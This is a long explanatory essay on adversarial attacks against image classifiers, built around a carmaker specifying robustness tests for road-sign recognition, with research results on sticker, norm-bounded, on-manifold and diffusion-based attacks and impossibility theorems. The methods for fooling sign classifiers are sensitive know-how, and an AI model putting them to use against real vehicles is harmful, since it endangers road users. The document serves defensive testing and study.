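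Results on real cars vary widely. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports printed signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands. Without access to the cars' networks, they used publicly available ones to design stickers meant to stop the cars from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection, succeeded in all three. The average success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6 per cent when transferring them between networks.

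One likely reason is that three of the four cars, after detecting a sign for one second, kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had driven past its position. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas one meant to plant a false sign has to work only once. An attack that succeeds in half the frames may therefore always fail to hide a sign but always succeed in planting one.

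The carmaker's classifier could have the second problem. If a sticker caused a misreading in 10 per cent of frames, and frames were independent, the chance of at least one misreading in ten frames would be 65 per cent. Frames from a single approach to a sign are not independent, but a car that stores any "speed limit 45" it reads would still be easier to fool than its per-frame accuracy suggests.

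### Images that people have to judge

Unrestricted attacks have no limit on the size of the change. They may recolour a wall or redraw a background, provided that people still see the same object. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) gives a definition with three conditions. Most people must give the altered image the same label as the original, the network must give it a different label, and people's average rating of how modified it looks must be within a margin Δ of their rating for real images.

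They tested the third condition on six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, a kind of image generator. The attacks targeted a network trained to resist L∞ changes of 4/255. Each of 346 participants rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). With Δ set at 0.2, all six attacks failed the condition. The least noticeable attack scored −0.52, against 0.59 for the real images shown with it, and caused the network to misclassify only 8 per cent of photographs. The most successful attack caused it to misclassify 92 per cent, but received the lowest rating because of its lurid colours.

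Automatic measures did not reproduce these judgements. A combined score from standard image-quality metrics ranked the most obvious attack first. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, flagged only 29 per cent of the images from the least noticeable attack. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, likewise treat recognition by a second network and perception by people as separate levels of evidence, neither of which implies the other. Human ratings are still affordable. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of assessing one attack at about £215.

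For road signs, their first condition matters more than their third. Drivers may well notice a sticker and ignore it, so the carmaker needs to know whether people still read "stop", not whether they suspect tampering. The ratings do not establish this. One of the diffusion attacks often drew the main object abstractly, and colour helps identify a road sign. Searching a generative model for natural-looking errors raises the separate question of whether such errors are adversarial at all.

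### Norm balls as a minimum test

Defenders of norm balls can accept all this and still use them. They see the ball as a minimum test that a network must pass to be safe, since a safe network would not change its answer when nothing visible has changed. They do not claim that passing is enough. The test is also exact and repeatable, and the altered inputs nearly always keep their original labels. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems.

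Passing a test on an L∞ ball is logically necessary for resisting a real attacker only if that attacker can make every change in the ball. Someone who uploads an edited image file can do this, but a vandal with a sticker cannot. A classifier could in principle withstand every sticker and still fail on an L∞ change that no vandal can produce. The case for using the ball on road signs therefore depends on evidence that robustness to changes in the ball carries over to stickers.

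Kang and colleagues trained networks on 100 classes of photographs and tested them against six attacks not used in training: elastic warps, fog, snow, L1 changes, changes to JPEG compression and a striped noise. A score of 100 against an attack means that a network does as well as networks trained against that attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against L∞ attacks | Mean score against six unseen attacks |
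|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 levels | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16 levels | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 levels | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, length 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Modest L∞ training tripled the score against unseen attacks. Training beyond about 8 levels lowered that score, although the L∞ score was higher than at 4 levels. L2 training carried over better than L∞ training to every unseen attack except fog, and combining the two raised the mean score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Training against a single attack gave scores above 80 on that attack, far above even the best general result.

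*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) looks more encouraging. It trained 80 combinations of pretrained network and loss on each of six datasets, using L∞ changes of 4/255, then measured accuracy on clean images, under attacks in three norms, and under common corruptions such as blur and snow. The average rank correlation between these measures was about 0.8, so networks that did well on one tended to do well on the others. The correlation was only 0.61 for small networks (5 to 10 million parameters), and a chip in a car may have room for nothing larger. The study also did not test stickers, and a correlation between rankings does not show that any network does well enough.

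Wu and colleagues tested stickers on 40 photographs of stop signs. The best of their L∞-trained classifiers stayed below 50 per cent accuracy against the stronger sticker attacks. Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, reached slightly more than 60 per cent. The same kinds of network were much more robust to the norm-bounded attacks they were trained against, which suggests a mismatch between the two perturbation sets rather than a general failure of training. Training on the rectangle model gave much better protection against physical attacks.

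Gilmer and colleagues found a more severe failure in the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attacks within its L∞ ball of radius 0.3. The network's accuracy fell to zero when they altered only the background around a digit, with no limit on the size of the change. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of how it worked.

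Testing within a small norm ball is thus a reasonable way to screen a road-sign classifier, since modest L∞ robustness tends to come with some robustness to other changes. However, the test provides poor evidence of robustness to stickers, even with a larger radius.

### A perturbation set for the sign classifier

The carmaker should plan for an attacker who can reach the sign but not the data inside the car. The car's computer security should deal with anyone who can edit the camera's output. The attacker may choose any correctly mounted sign and wants people to still read it correctly. The carmaker should also assume that the attacker knows the network's parameters, since anyone can buy a car and take it apart. Most attacks made without knowing the parameters failed on real cars, but two worked every time.

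The following limits are illustrative, but each rests on something that the carmaker can measure.

| Alteration | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | At most two rectangles, together covering 256 of the 4,096 pixel positions, with any pattern | What passes for ordinary vandalism |
| Framing | Shifts of 3 pixels, rotations of 7 degrees, scaling by 10 per cent | Cropping errors in recorded drives |
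| Fog, snow and fading | The strength at which 95 per cent of readers still name the sign | Reader tests |
| Small pixel changes | L∞ radius of 4/255, on crops with a contrast of at least 16 levels | At least half the contrast remains |

If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the crop, the sticker limit amounts to one square of about 19 centimetres. That is large enough to matter but leaves the word "STOP" mostly legible. The square fits in 2,401 positions, so a tester can try them all and search for the worst pattern at each. The sticker must stay the same for the whole approach while the framing varies, because the attacker controls the sticker but not the framing. Testers should also use a quarter and a half of each limit, so that a supplier can't tune the network to one size.

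The L∞ radius is small because this part is only a screening test. In Kang and colleagues' results, training at a radius of 4 levels gave most of the benefit against unseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Their photographs were not of road signs, so the carmaker would need to repeat the comparison.

Two additions guard against attacks that the table does not list. A minimum clean accuracy limits the test set attack. As Gilmer and colleagues recommend, testers also keep some kinds of alteration secret from the supplier, such as graffiti strokes, mud and peeling paint. Posters over the whole sign stay outside the set and, like the repainted 40, have to be detected using the map.

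### How a wrong choice would show

If the set is too narrow, results on the listed and the secret alterations will diverge. Suppose a new version of the network raises accuracy under the listed stickers from 60 to 75 per cent, while accuracy under the secret graffiti strokes falls from 70 to 62. The network has become more robust to rectangular stickers but less robust to other marks, much as heavy L∞ training raised one score in Kang and colleagues' tests and lowered the other. Photographs of defaced road signs provide a second check. If a third of them show more or larger marks than the limits allow, the limits are too tight to cover real vandalism.

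People can check whether the set is too wide by reading the signs in a sample of altered crops. If they see a different sign in 40 of 500 crops, the set contains many alterations that change the right answer. A sharp drop in every supplier's clean accuracy would be weaker evidence that the set is too wide, because it could also mean that the task is hard.

Finally, the carmaker should print some of the worst stickers, put them on signs and drive the car past. If stickers that fool the classifier in simulation rarely affect the car, the set may be harsher than real driving conditions, or the car's memory and map may be correcting the errors. If the car misreads signs with stickers that the classifier handled well in simulation, the simulation has left out something important, such as glare, motion blur or the way the car combines frames.

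## Whether on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors

Some of the altered crops that fool the carmaker's classifier could occur without an attacker. Suppose a tester searches for the worst combination of tilt and fading and finds a 40 sign that the network classifies as a 45. The supplier might reply that real signs also tilt and fade, so this is an ordinary mistake that the limit on clean accuracy already covers. If so, such errors need no separate test.

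Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made the general case for this reply in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They argued that an adversarial example that is a possible natural input is simply a generalisation error, meaning an error on a new input from the training distribution.

### The manifold assumption

Almost none of the possible 64-by-64 images look like a road sign, and one with 12,288 randomly chosen values looks like coloured static. A few dozen numbers may be enough to describe a real crop, covering the type of sign, its distance and tilt, the light, the fog and the dirt. As those numbers vary, the crops trace out a curved surface with a few dozen dimensions inside the 12,288-dimensional space of images. This surface is the data manifold, and the manifold assumption is that natural inputs lie on it or close to it. A small step along the surface gives another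 natural crop, such as the same sign tilted a little further, while a small step at right angles to it gives a picture no camera would record, such as a sign overlaid with a faint, precise pattern of coloured dots.

Many researchers have used the manifold assumption to explain adversarial examples. Training shows a network only natural images, so it does little to determine how the network behaves off the manifold, and attackers find errors there. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) proposes that training tends to stop while the decision boundary is still too close to the data. Where two classes overlap along the manifold, a network can separate them only by slight differences in other directions, and training converges slowly in those directions.

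Errors also exist on the manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) searched for them in an artificial dataset of concentric spheres. Salvatore and colleagues cite later results from Stutz and colleagues to argue that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

### Searching among natural images

Let p(y|x) again be the true probability of label y given the image x. Stutz and colleagues call x̃, an altered version of an image with label y, an on-manifold adversarial example if

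f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y|x̃) > p(y′|x̃) for every other label y′.

Under the definition, the network must misclassify x̃ even though the original label is still the most probable one. This excludes the foggy 40 that an attacker has turned into a 45. x̃ must also be a possible natural image, because the true probabilities are meaningful only for such images.

Stutz and colleagues used the same condition to challenge an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness must conflict. In a two-feature version of that argument, one feature centres on +3 for one class and on −3 for the other, and the attacker may shift it by 6. An input moved from +3 to −3 almost certainly belongs to the other class, so it is not an adversarial example under this definition. Stutz and colleagues grant that other definitions may lead to different conclusions.

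To find on-manifold examples, they used generative models, which are networks that produce images. The model's decoder turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image, and its encoder finds the code for a given image. The attack then solves

maximise L(θ, dec(z + ζ), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

This is the usual attack problem, except that the attacker alters the code instead of the pixels. Stutz and colleagues solved it with projected gradient descent and set η at 0.3. They trained a separate generative model for each class, so that a model trained only on 5s would still generate 5s when the code was altered.

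They applied this to four datasets. They built one, FONTS, by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces by known formulas, so its manifold is known exactly. The generative models only approximate the manifolds of the other three, which are EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the network had to classify as male or female). To vary the test error, they trained the same kind of network on sets of 250 to 40,000 images.

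### What they found

Ordinary attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the image on the manifold nearest to an ordinary adversarial example from FONTS, they nearly always got the original image back. Their explanation is that a well-trained network's loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold. Moving along the manifold therefore barely changes the loss, so the gradient must point away from the manifold.

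The right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction would also be almost perpendicular to the manifold. With the letter and typeface fixed, the FONTS manifold has six dimensions in a space of 784, so more than 99 per cent of a random direction's length would be at right angles to it. Comparisons of distance are more informative. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) forced projected gradient descent to stay either on or off an approximate manifold. On three image datasets, the on-manifold attack needed changes 3.6 to 6.2 times as large as an unrestricted attack, while the off-manifold attack needed changes only 1 to 3 per cent larger. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on image-text models also push the models' internal representations of images away from the region that clean images occupy.

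The success rate of on-manifold attacks fell with test error, closely on FONTS and EMNIST and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated errors were less like real ones. The relationship also appeared on CelebA, although most of the altered faces did not look realistic. By contrast, the success rate of ordinary attacks on normally trained networks hardly changed with test error. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, and that better generalisation from more data does not make a given kind of network less robust.

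A simpler explanation for the flat line for ordinary attacks may be that their success rate was already near its maximum. Their L∞ limit of 0.3 lets every pixel change by nearly a third of its range, and against one type of network they succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time whatever the test error. Against adversarially trained networks, where the success rate had more room to vary, it was clearly related to test error.

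They also found that adversarial training could match the accuracy of normal training on FONTS with about 1.5 to 2 times as much data. More data may therefore recover some of the clean accuracy that adversarial training usually loses. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found similar evidence for photographs. Adding synthetic images consistently helped adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

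On-manifold adversarial training runs the latent search during training, so the network learns from the hardest natural variants of each image. On FONTS this lowered test error considerably, especially with few training images. The benefit shrank as the manifold became harder to approximate and largely vanished on Fashion-MNIST. Stutz and colleagues recovered it by replacing the generative model with a search for the worst shift, shear, scale and rotation of each image, which also worked better than applying random ones. The carmaker could easily do the same, since it knows how a sign's image changes with the camera's position.

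### What "non-zero probability" can mean

Stutz and colleagues reason that on-manifold adversarial examples have non-zero probability under the data distribution, and so are merely generalisation errors. Taken literally, this fails. In a continuous distribution every single image has probability zero, including the ones that the network reads correctly. (Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so a particular crop may have a probability above zero, but it is far too small for anyone to expect to meet that crop.)

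The argument needs an error region of positive measure, meaning a set of misclassified natural images that a random draw has a positive probability of hitting. Such a region usually exists. Suppose x̃ lies in the support of the distribution, so every neighbourhood of x̃ has positive probability. If the network's scores and the true class probabilities are both continuous, and neither has a tie for the highest value at x̃, then the network also misclassifies every natural image close enough to x̃. Together, these images have positive probability.

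An on-manifold adversarial example therefore proves that the generalisation error is above zero, but not how far above. The patch could contain one natural image in a hundred or one in a trillion. A low generalisation error also does not limit how many inputs an attacker can exploit, because it is an average over inputs, and an attacker can search for the rare ones that the model misclassifies.

Mud on road signs shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 5 per cent of signs have a splash of mud covering a 16-by-16-pixel square, that the splash is equally likely to land in any of 2,401 positions, and that every sign has two positions where mud makes the network misread it. The error rate from mud is then 0.05 × 2/2,401, or about 0.004 per cent, and a test set of 1,000 crops would probably contain no such error. Yet a vandal with a copy of the network could make it misread every sign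 by putting mud in one of those two positions, and the resulting images would all be natural.

An input can also be near an error that an attacker cannot find. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, distinguishes the share of natural inputs within a given distance of an error from whether a particular attack can reach that error with the information it has. An on-manifold attack can fail even when an error is nearby, so its failure is no better proof of safety than the failure of an ordinary attack.

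### A known manifold and 66 million images

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) provides the best evidence for the supplier's side. Its networks classified curves by whether they cross themselves. A program drew each curve from a list of 1,200 numbers and computed the correct answer, so both the manifold and the true labels were known exactly. Kindermans and Staats recomputed the label after each latent attack, so they could count errors by the error-region definition, which is rarely possible with photographs.

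A network trained on about 66 million images, with none repeated, classified 98.75 per cent of clean test images correctly and 94.8 per cent under the most effective on-manifold attack. An ordinary attack with an L2 perturbation of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86 per cent. At twice the resolution, accuracy was 99.59 per cent on clean images and 98.62 per cent under on-manifold attack.

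Kindermans and Staats called many of the remaining errors excusable. They rated an image as more difficult the less its latent code had to change to reach the true boundary, where the correct answer changes. Of the misclassified test images, 53 per cent were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 6 per cent of images overall. The on-manifold adversarial errors were farther from the boundary than ordinary test errors but closer than typical images, and many of them look ambiguous to people. Pixel attacks, by contrast, succeeded on easy and difficult images alike.

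They then added random noise to the training images, which in effect thickens the manifold to include small pixel changes. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 per cent, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult images. The attack still reduced accuracy much more than random noise of the same length, even though both kinds of altered image were equally probable under the thickened distribution. Since the attacker had not left the training distribution, the gap again reflects the difference between searching for errors and averaging over random changes.

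These results support Stutz and colleagues under nearly ideal conditions, with two reservations. First, the on-manifold attack still raised the error rate about fourfold, from 1.25 to 5.2 per cent, and more than threefold at the higher resolution. Second, the true increase is probably larger. When Kindermans and Staats allowed bigger changes to the latent code, accuracy went back up, because the curves often became easier to classify. Worst-case accuracy cannot rise when more changes are allowed, since the smaller changes are still permitted, so the search must have missed errors it had found before.

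The other reservation is the amount of data, since few carmakers will have 66 million correctly labelled signs. The same network reached only 89.35 per cent clean accuracy with about 33,000 training images, and 97.95 per cent with 2 million.

### Photographs and approximate manifolds

Networks trained on ordinary photographs do far worse. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), Xiao, Yang and colleagues attacked pixels and latent codes in turn and trained networks against each attack. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

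| Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| Adversarial, on pixels | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| Adversarial, on latent codes | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
| Adversarial, on both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |

On ImageNet, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 74.72 per cent on clean images to 0.26 per cent under the latent attack. If latent attacks only find natural images, accurate networks have on-manifold errors close to nearly every photograph, and we can learn almost nothing about them from test error. Latent training raised clean accuracy on ImageNet to 78.10 per cent, as Stutz and colleagues would predict, but lowered it by 13 points on CIFAR-10.

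Xiao and colleagues use a model in which each class is a cloud of points to explain why neither kind of training protects against the other kind of attack. The loss rises fastest in directions in which natural images hardly vary, so pixel attacks change images in those directions. Adversarial training makes the network resist these changes but does little to protect it against changes in the directions in which natural images do vary. So for the carmaker, passing the L∞ screening test is little evidence of how well the network handles unusual tilts, shadows or dirt.

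Probably not all of these altered photographs were natural, though. The generative models are approximations, and the latent attack doesn't directly limit how far the pixels change. Xiao and colleagues also tried a method that does, and that restricts changes to directions in which the training images of a class vary a lot. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent when the attack could use the 500 most variable directions, and to 22 per cent with the 500 least variable. This seems to conflict with *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, which found that on-manifold errors are much farther away than others. But the two works approximate the manifold differently, and a shift along 500 variable directions need not produce a natural photograph.

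Searching an approximate manifold can produce unnatural images and can also miss errors. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the latent space of the image generator Stable Diffusion and produces smooth, blotchy alterations suited to fooling other networks, but the method does not guarantee a natural image. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that the images a generator can produce often include none of the errors within a small norm ball, partly because the generator cannot reproduce the original photograph exactly. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) pursues formal guarantees against meaningful changes, but any guarantee that relies on a generator covers only the images that the generator can produce.

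Keeping the true label fixed is also difficult. When Stutz and colleagues used one generative model for all classes, changing the latent code by as little as 0.1 sometimes turned one character into another, and training on those images slightly lowered accuracy. Using a separate model for each class reduces this problem, but Kindermans and Staats object that this treats the classes as disconnected, when a handwritten 1 and a 7 can look identical. For road signs, separate models would leave out foggy crops that could show either a 40 or a 45.

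### Tests with diffusion models

Recent attacks use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) surveys these attacks and describes a common method, which converts a photograph into the diffusion model's latent code, adjusts the code to raise the classifier's loss, and generates an image from the result.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, tried to generate images that resemble real test errors. They observe that many such errors come from misleading context, as when a network that associates sharks with the sea misclassifies a shark lying on sand. When they only pushed the diffusion process towards a wrong label, they got nearly the same image as without the push, plus a small perturbation, which amounts to an ordinary adversarial example. They therefore steered the process towards images that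 combine features of the true class and the wrong one. They also averaged the classifier's gradient over transformed copies of the image, which cancels out fragile pixel patterns.

Images they made to fool one network into choosing a wrong class similar to the true one fooled nine networks, including the original, 68.2 per cent of the time on average. The figure for AutoAttack was 18.4 per cent. Their images also fooled an adversarially trained network 65.3 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that natural errors come from shortcuts that many networks learn and that norm-bounded training does not remove.

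The evidence that these images are natural is mixed. Collins and colleagues measured the statistical distance between them and ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that networks misclassify. With randomly chosen wrong classes, the distance was 77.3, against 92.4 for the simple push. With similar wrong classes, which gave the better-looking images and the 68.2 per cent above, it was 95.9, slightly worse than the simple push. Some of the images aimed at the largest network had visible defects that inflated the success rate. A high success rate after deliberate steering shows that natural-looking errors can be found, but not how often they would occur in real photographs.

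### Accuracy limit or attack test

For a robustness requirement, who chooses the input matters more than whether the input lies on the manifold. A photograph of a real sign with a real sticker on it is a natural image, and people put stickers on signs long before anyone attacked neural networks. If the data distribution includes such signs, then a sticker that a vandal chooses because it makes a car misread a stop sign is an on-manifold adversarial example, and the misreading is a generalisation error. Classifying it that way may help engineers choose a remedy, such as more varied training data, but the car still drives past the sign, and the error is no harder to cause.

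The accuracy limit should therefore cover errors on crops that testers draw at random from recorded drives, with tilt, fog, mud and existing graffiti as common as they are on the road. Excusable errors should count too, as long as people agree on what the sign shows. If people can read a faint 40 and the car reads 45, the mistake is no safer for being understandable. But a cluster of such errors near the boundary between two classes suggests that a better network may not help much, and that the car should rely more on its map.

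The attack test should cover every error that a tester can cause through a choice that an attacker could also make, even if the same crop might occur by chance. In the mud example, the error rate measured against the accuracy limit would be 0.004 per cent, while the attack test would record a failure on every sign. Both figures are correct, and the specification needs both.

On this basis the supplier is right about the 40 sign at the start. Nobody chooses how a sign tilts and fades, so the error should count only in proportion to how often such signs occur, although the supplier would be wise to add similar crops to the training data. The same reply would fail for mud or stickers, which an attacker could apply. The requirement could read: "Errors on randomly sampled crops count towards the accuracy limit. Errors found by varying what an attacker controls count towards the attack limit, whether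 or not the altered crop could occur naturally."

The attack test should not be split into natural and unnatural changes that are run separately, because a classifier can pass both parts and still fail completely. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove this in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, using an example in which the manifold is a line of length 1 in a plane and every point on it has the same label. The classifier is right everywhere on the line, so its test error and on-manifold risk are both zero. Its decision boundary runs parallel to the line, beyond the attacker's reach of ε, except at n narrow notches where it comes within ε/2. An attacker who can only move at right angles to the line succeeds only from directly below a notch, and the notches cover 1/n of the line. If there are enough notches, an attacker who can move in any direction can reach one from anywhere on the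 line. With ε = 0.1 and 100 notches, the risk is 1 per cent for moves at right angles and 100 per cent for moves in any direction.

The carmaker's testers should therefore apply stickers and small pixel changes to tilted, faded and muddy crops as well as to clean ones.

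## What the impossibility theorems prove about zero adversarial examples

The carmaker has decided which altered sign crops to test and which answers count as errors. It could then apply the strict criterion, which allows no errors. In 2018, several groups proved theorems that seem to show no classifier can meet this criterion, and a supplier whose network fails may well cite them. The proofs are sound, but whether they apply to road signs depends on how each theorem defines an error and on whether sign crops are distributed as it assumes.

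### How a 1 per cent error rate puts most inputs at risk

A classifier's ordinary error rate is the measure of its error region, the set of inputs it mislabels. Enlarging this region by a distance r adds every input that an attacker can turn into an error by changing it by at most r. On a line this adds little, because an interval grows only at its two ends, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a small enlargement can take a region from 1 per cent of the space to nearly all of it.

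Diochnos and colleagues worked this out for the Boolean cube, the set of all strings of n bits. Every string is equally likely, and the distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. The number of ones in a random string averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For 10,000 bits the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so almost all strings have between 4,850 and 5,150 ones.

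Suppose a classifier of 10,000-bit strings errs only on the 1 per cent of strings with the fewest ones. The number of ones is approximately normally distributed, so these strings lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the average, which means they have up to about 4,883 ones. An attacker who starts from a string with 5,000 ones can reach an error by turning 117 of them into zeros. Half of all strings have 5,000 ones or fewer, so 117 flips are enough for half of all inputs. For strings of n bits, the standard deviation is √n/2, so the number of flips needed is 2.33 × √n/2, or about 1.17√n. Twice as many flips are enough for 99 per cent of inputs.

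Any other error region of the same size is at least as easy to reach as the set of strings with the fewest ones. Those strings form a ball centred on the string of zeros. By Harper's isoperimetric inequality, of all regions with a given measure, a ball grows the least when every point within a fixed distance is added.

Improving the classifier's accuracy only slowly increases the number of flips an attacker needs. If the classifier erred on one string in a million, the errors would begin 4.75 standard deviations below the average, and the attacker would need 238 flips. That is only about twice the number needed at an error rate of 1%, which is ten thousand times higher.

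Mahloujifar and colleagues showed that the argument does not need an exact isoperimetric inequality. Let α(b) be the largest share of the space that can lie farther than b from a set containing at least half of the space. A space is concentrated if α(b) is tiny even for small b. Suppose that the error rate exceeds α(b), but an attacker with budget b can reach an error from at most half of all inputs. The other inputs, which are safe from this attacker, make up at least half of the space, so at most a share α(b) of the space lies farther than b from all of them. The error region is larger than α(b), so it must contain a point within b of a safe input, which is a contradiction because the attacker could reach that error. The attacker can therefore reach an error from more than half of all inputs, and with an additional budget of b₂, from all but at most a share α(b₂).

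Many familiar spaces are concentrated, including n-dimensional spheres, n-dimensional normal distributions and strings of n independent symbols, whatever the distribution of each symbol. In these spaces, the necessary change, relative to the size of a typical input, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### Spheres, generated images and bounded densities

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that must say which of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lies on (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*). If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 99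 per cent accuracy in 500 dimensions, this limit is about 0.10, while two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

Networks came close to this limit in practice. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million test points, but projected gradient descent along the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs. Wherever they could estimate the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum that rate allows.

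Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generative model describes the data. The model turns d independent, normally distributed numbers into an image, and moving those numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²)

of the images change label within a distance η. At η = 2L this is 83 per cent. With suitable scaling, a typical image has a norm of about √d. For L = 1 and d = 10,000, a change of only 2 per cent is therefore enough for 83 per cent of images.

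Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without a generator. Their images fill a cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1, and no class has a probability density above U at any point. If the classifier assigns a class at most half of the cube, then a random image from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε with a probability of at least

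1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For images spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the probability at ε = 1 exceeds 99.9 per cent. An alteration of length 1 is tiny for a road-sign crop, since changing every value by 8 levels is an alteration of length 3.5.

| Assumed data | Definition of error | Needs an initial error rate? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings of n bits | Error region | Yes | 1.17√n flips raise errors from 1 to 50 per cent |
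| Points on a sphere in n dimensions | Error region | Yes | Average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n |
| Any concentrated space | Error region | Yes | Most inputs are within b of an error if the error rate exceeds α(b) |
| Images from a smooth generator | Prediction change | No | 83 per cent of labels change within 2L |
| Images with density at most U | Corrupted instance | No | Nearly all images are at risk, unless U is very large |

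The last two results apply even to a perfect classifier, but only because their definitions count its correct answers beyond the true boundary as errors. The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues covers every function that labels images, including human vision. They conclude that if small changes do not fool people, a smooth generator with very many latent dimensions cannot correctly describe natural images.

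The carmaker's requirement compares the network's answer with what the altered crop shows, which is the error-region definition. The theorems that use this definition all assume that the classifier already makes some errors, so they don't rule out a classifier that makes no errors.

### A network with no errors on the spheres

Gilmer and colleagues trained such a classifier for their own task. The network has a single hidden layer that squares its values, so the decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients. The network labels every point on both spheres correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on 50 million points, all the coefficients were in this range.

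When trained on 1 million points, the same network also made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range. On a typical input, the errors from coefficients that were too large cancelled the errors from those that were too small. An attacker can choose an input on which they do not cancel.

Ordinary training does not preserve even a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with correct coefficients and continued training, adversarial examples reappeared within about 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because greater confidence on typical points improves the training objective.

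*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) found another solution, using features computed from the distances between data points. These features give a near-perfect classifier for the spheres even under attack. The obvious method of copying the label of the nearest training point fails because two random points on the outer sphere are typically 1.84 apart, while an outer point is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner sphere.

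### Why images may escape the theorems

Road-sign crops do not fill the cube of possible images evenly. Suppose each pixel value in a class were random within a known half of its range. The density U would be 2 to the power of 12,288, and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 37. Turning a 16-by-16-pixel square from black to white changes the image by only 27.7. Real crops occupy a far smaller part of the cube than in this example, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

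How often adversarial examples must occur also depends on the norm. Suppose images are spread evenly over a unit cube, and a classifier splits the cube in half by the value of a single pixel. Under the L∞ norm with a radius of 8/255, an attacker can cross the boundary only if that pixel is within 8/255 of the dividing value, as it is in about 6 per cent of images. This share stays the same however many pixels the images have. Shafahi and colleagues also found their L∞ guarantee on the cube weak, and pointed to sets that grow almost as slowly as the guarantee allows.

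High dimensionality alone does not make adversarial examples inevitable. Shafahi and colleagues proved this by replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. The L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier and the L2 norm of the image both grow by a factor of b, so the relative size of the change stays the same. A higher-resolution camera would not, by itself, make the carmaker's task harder in principle.

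"Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?" suggests that the complexity of images may matter more than their dimension. CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have about the same number of values (3,072 and 3,136), but networks were far easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Because the comparison uses trained networks, the difference could come from limits set by the data, shortcomings in training, or both.

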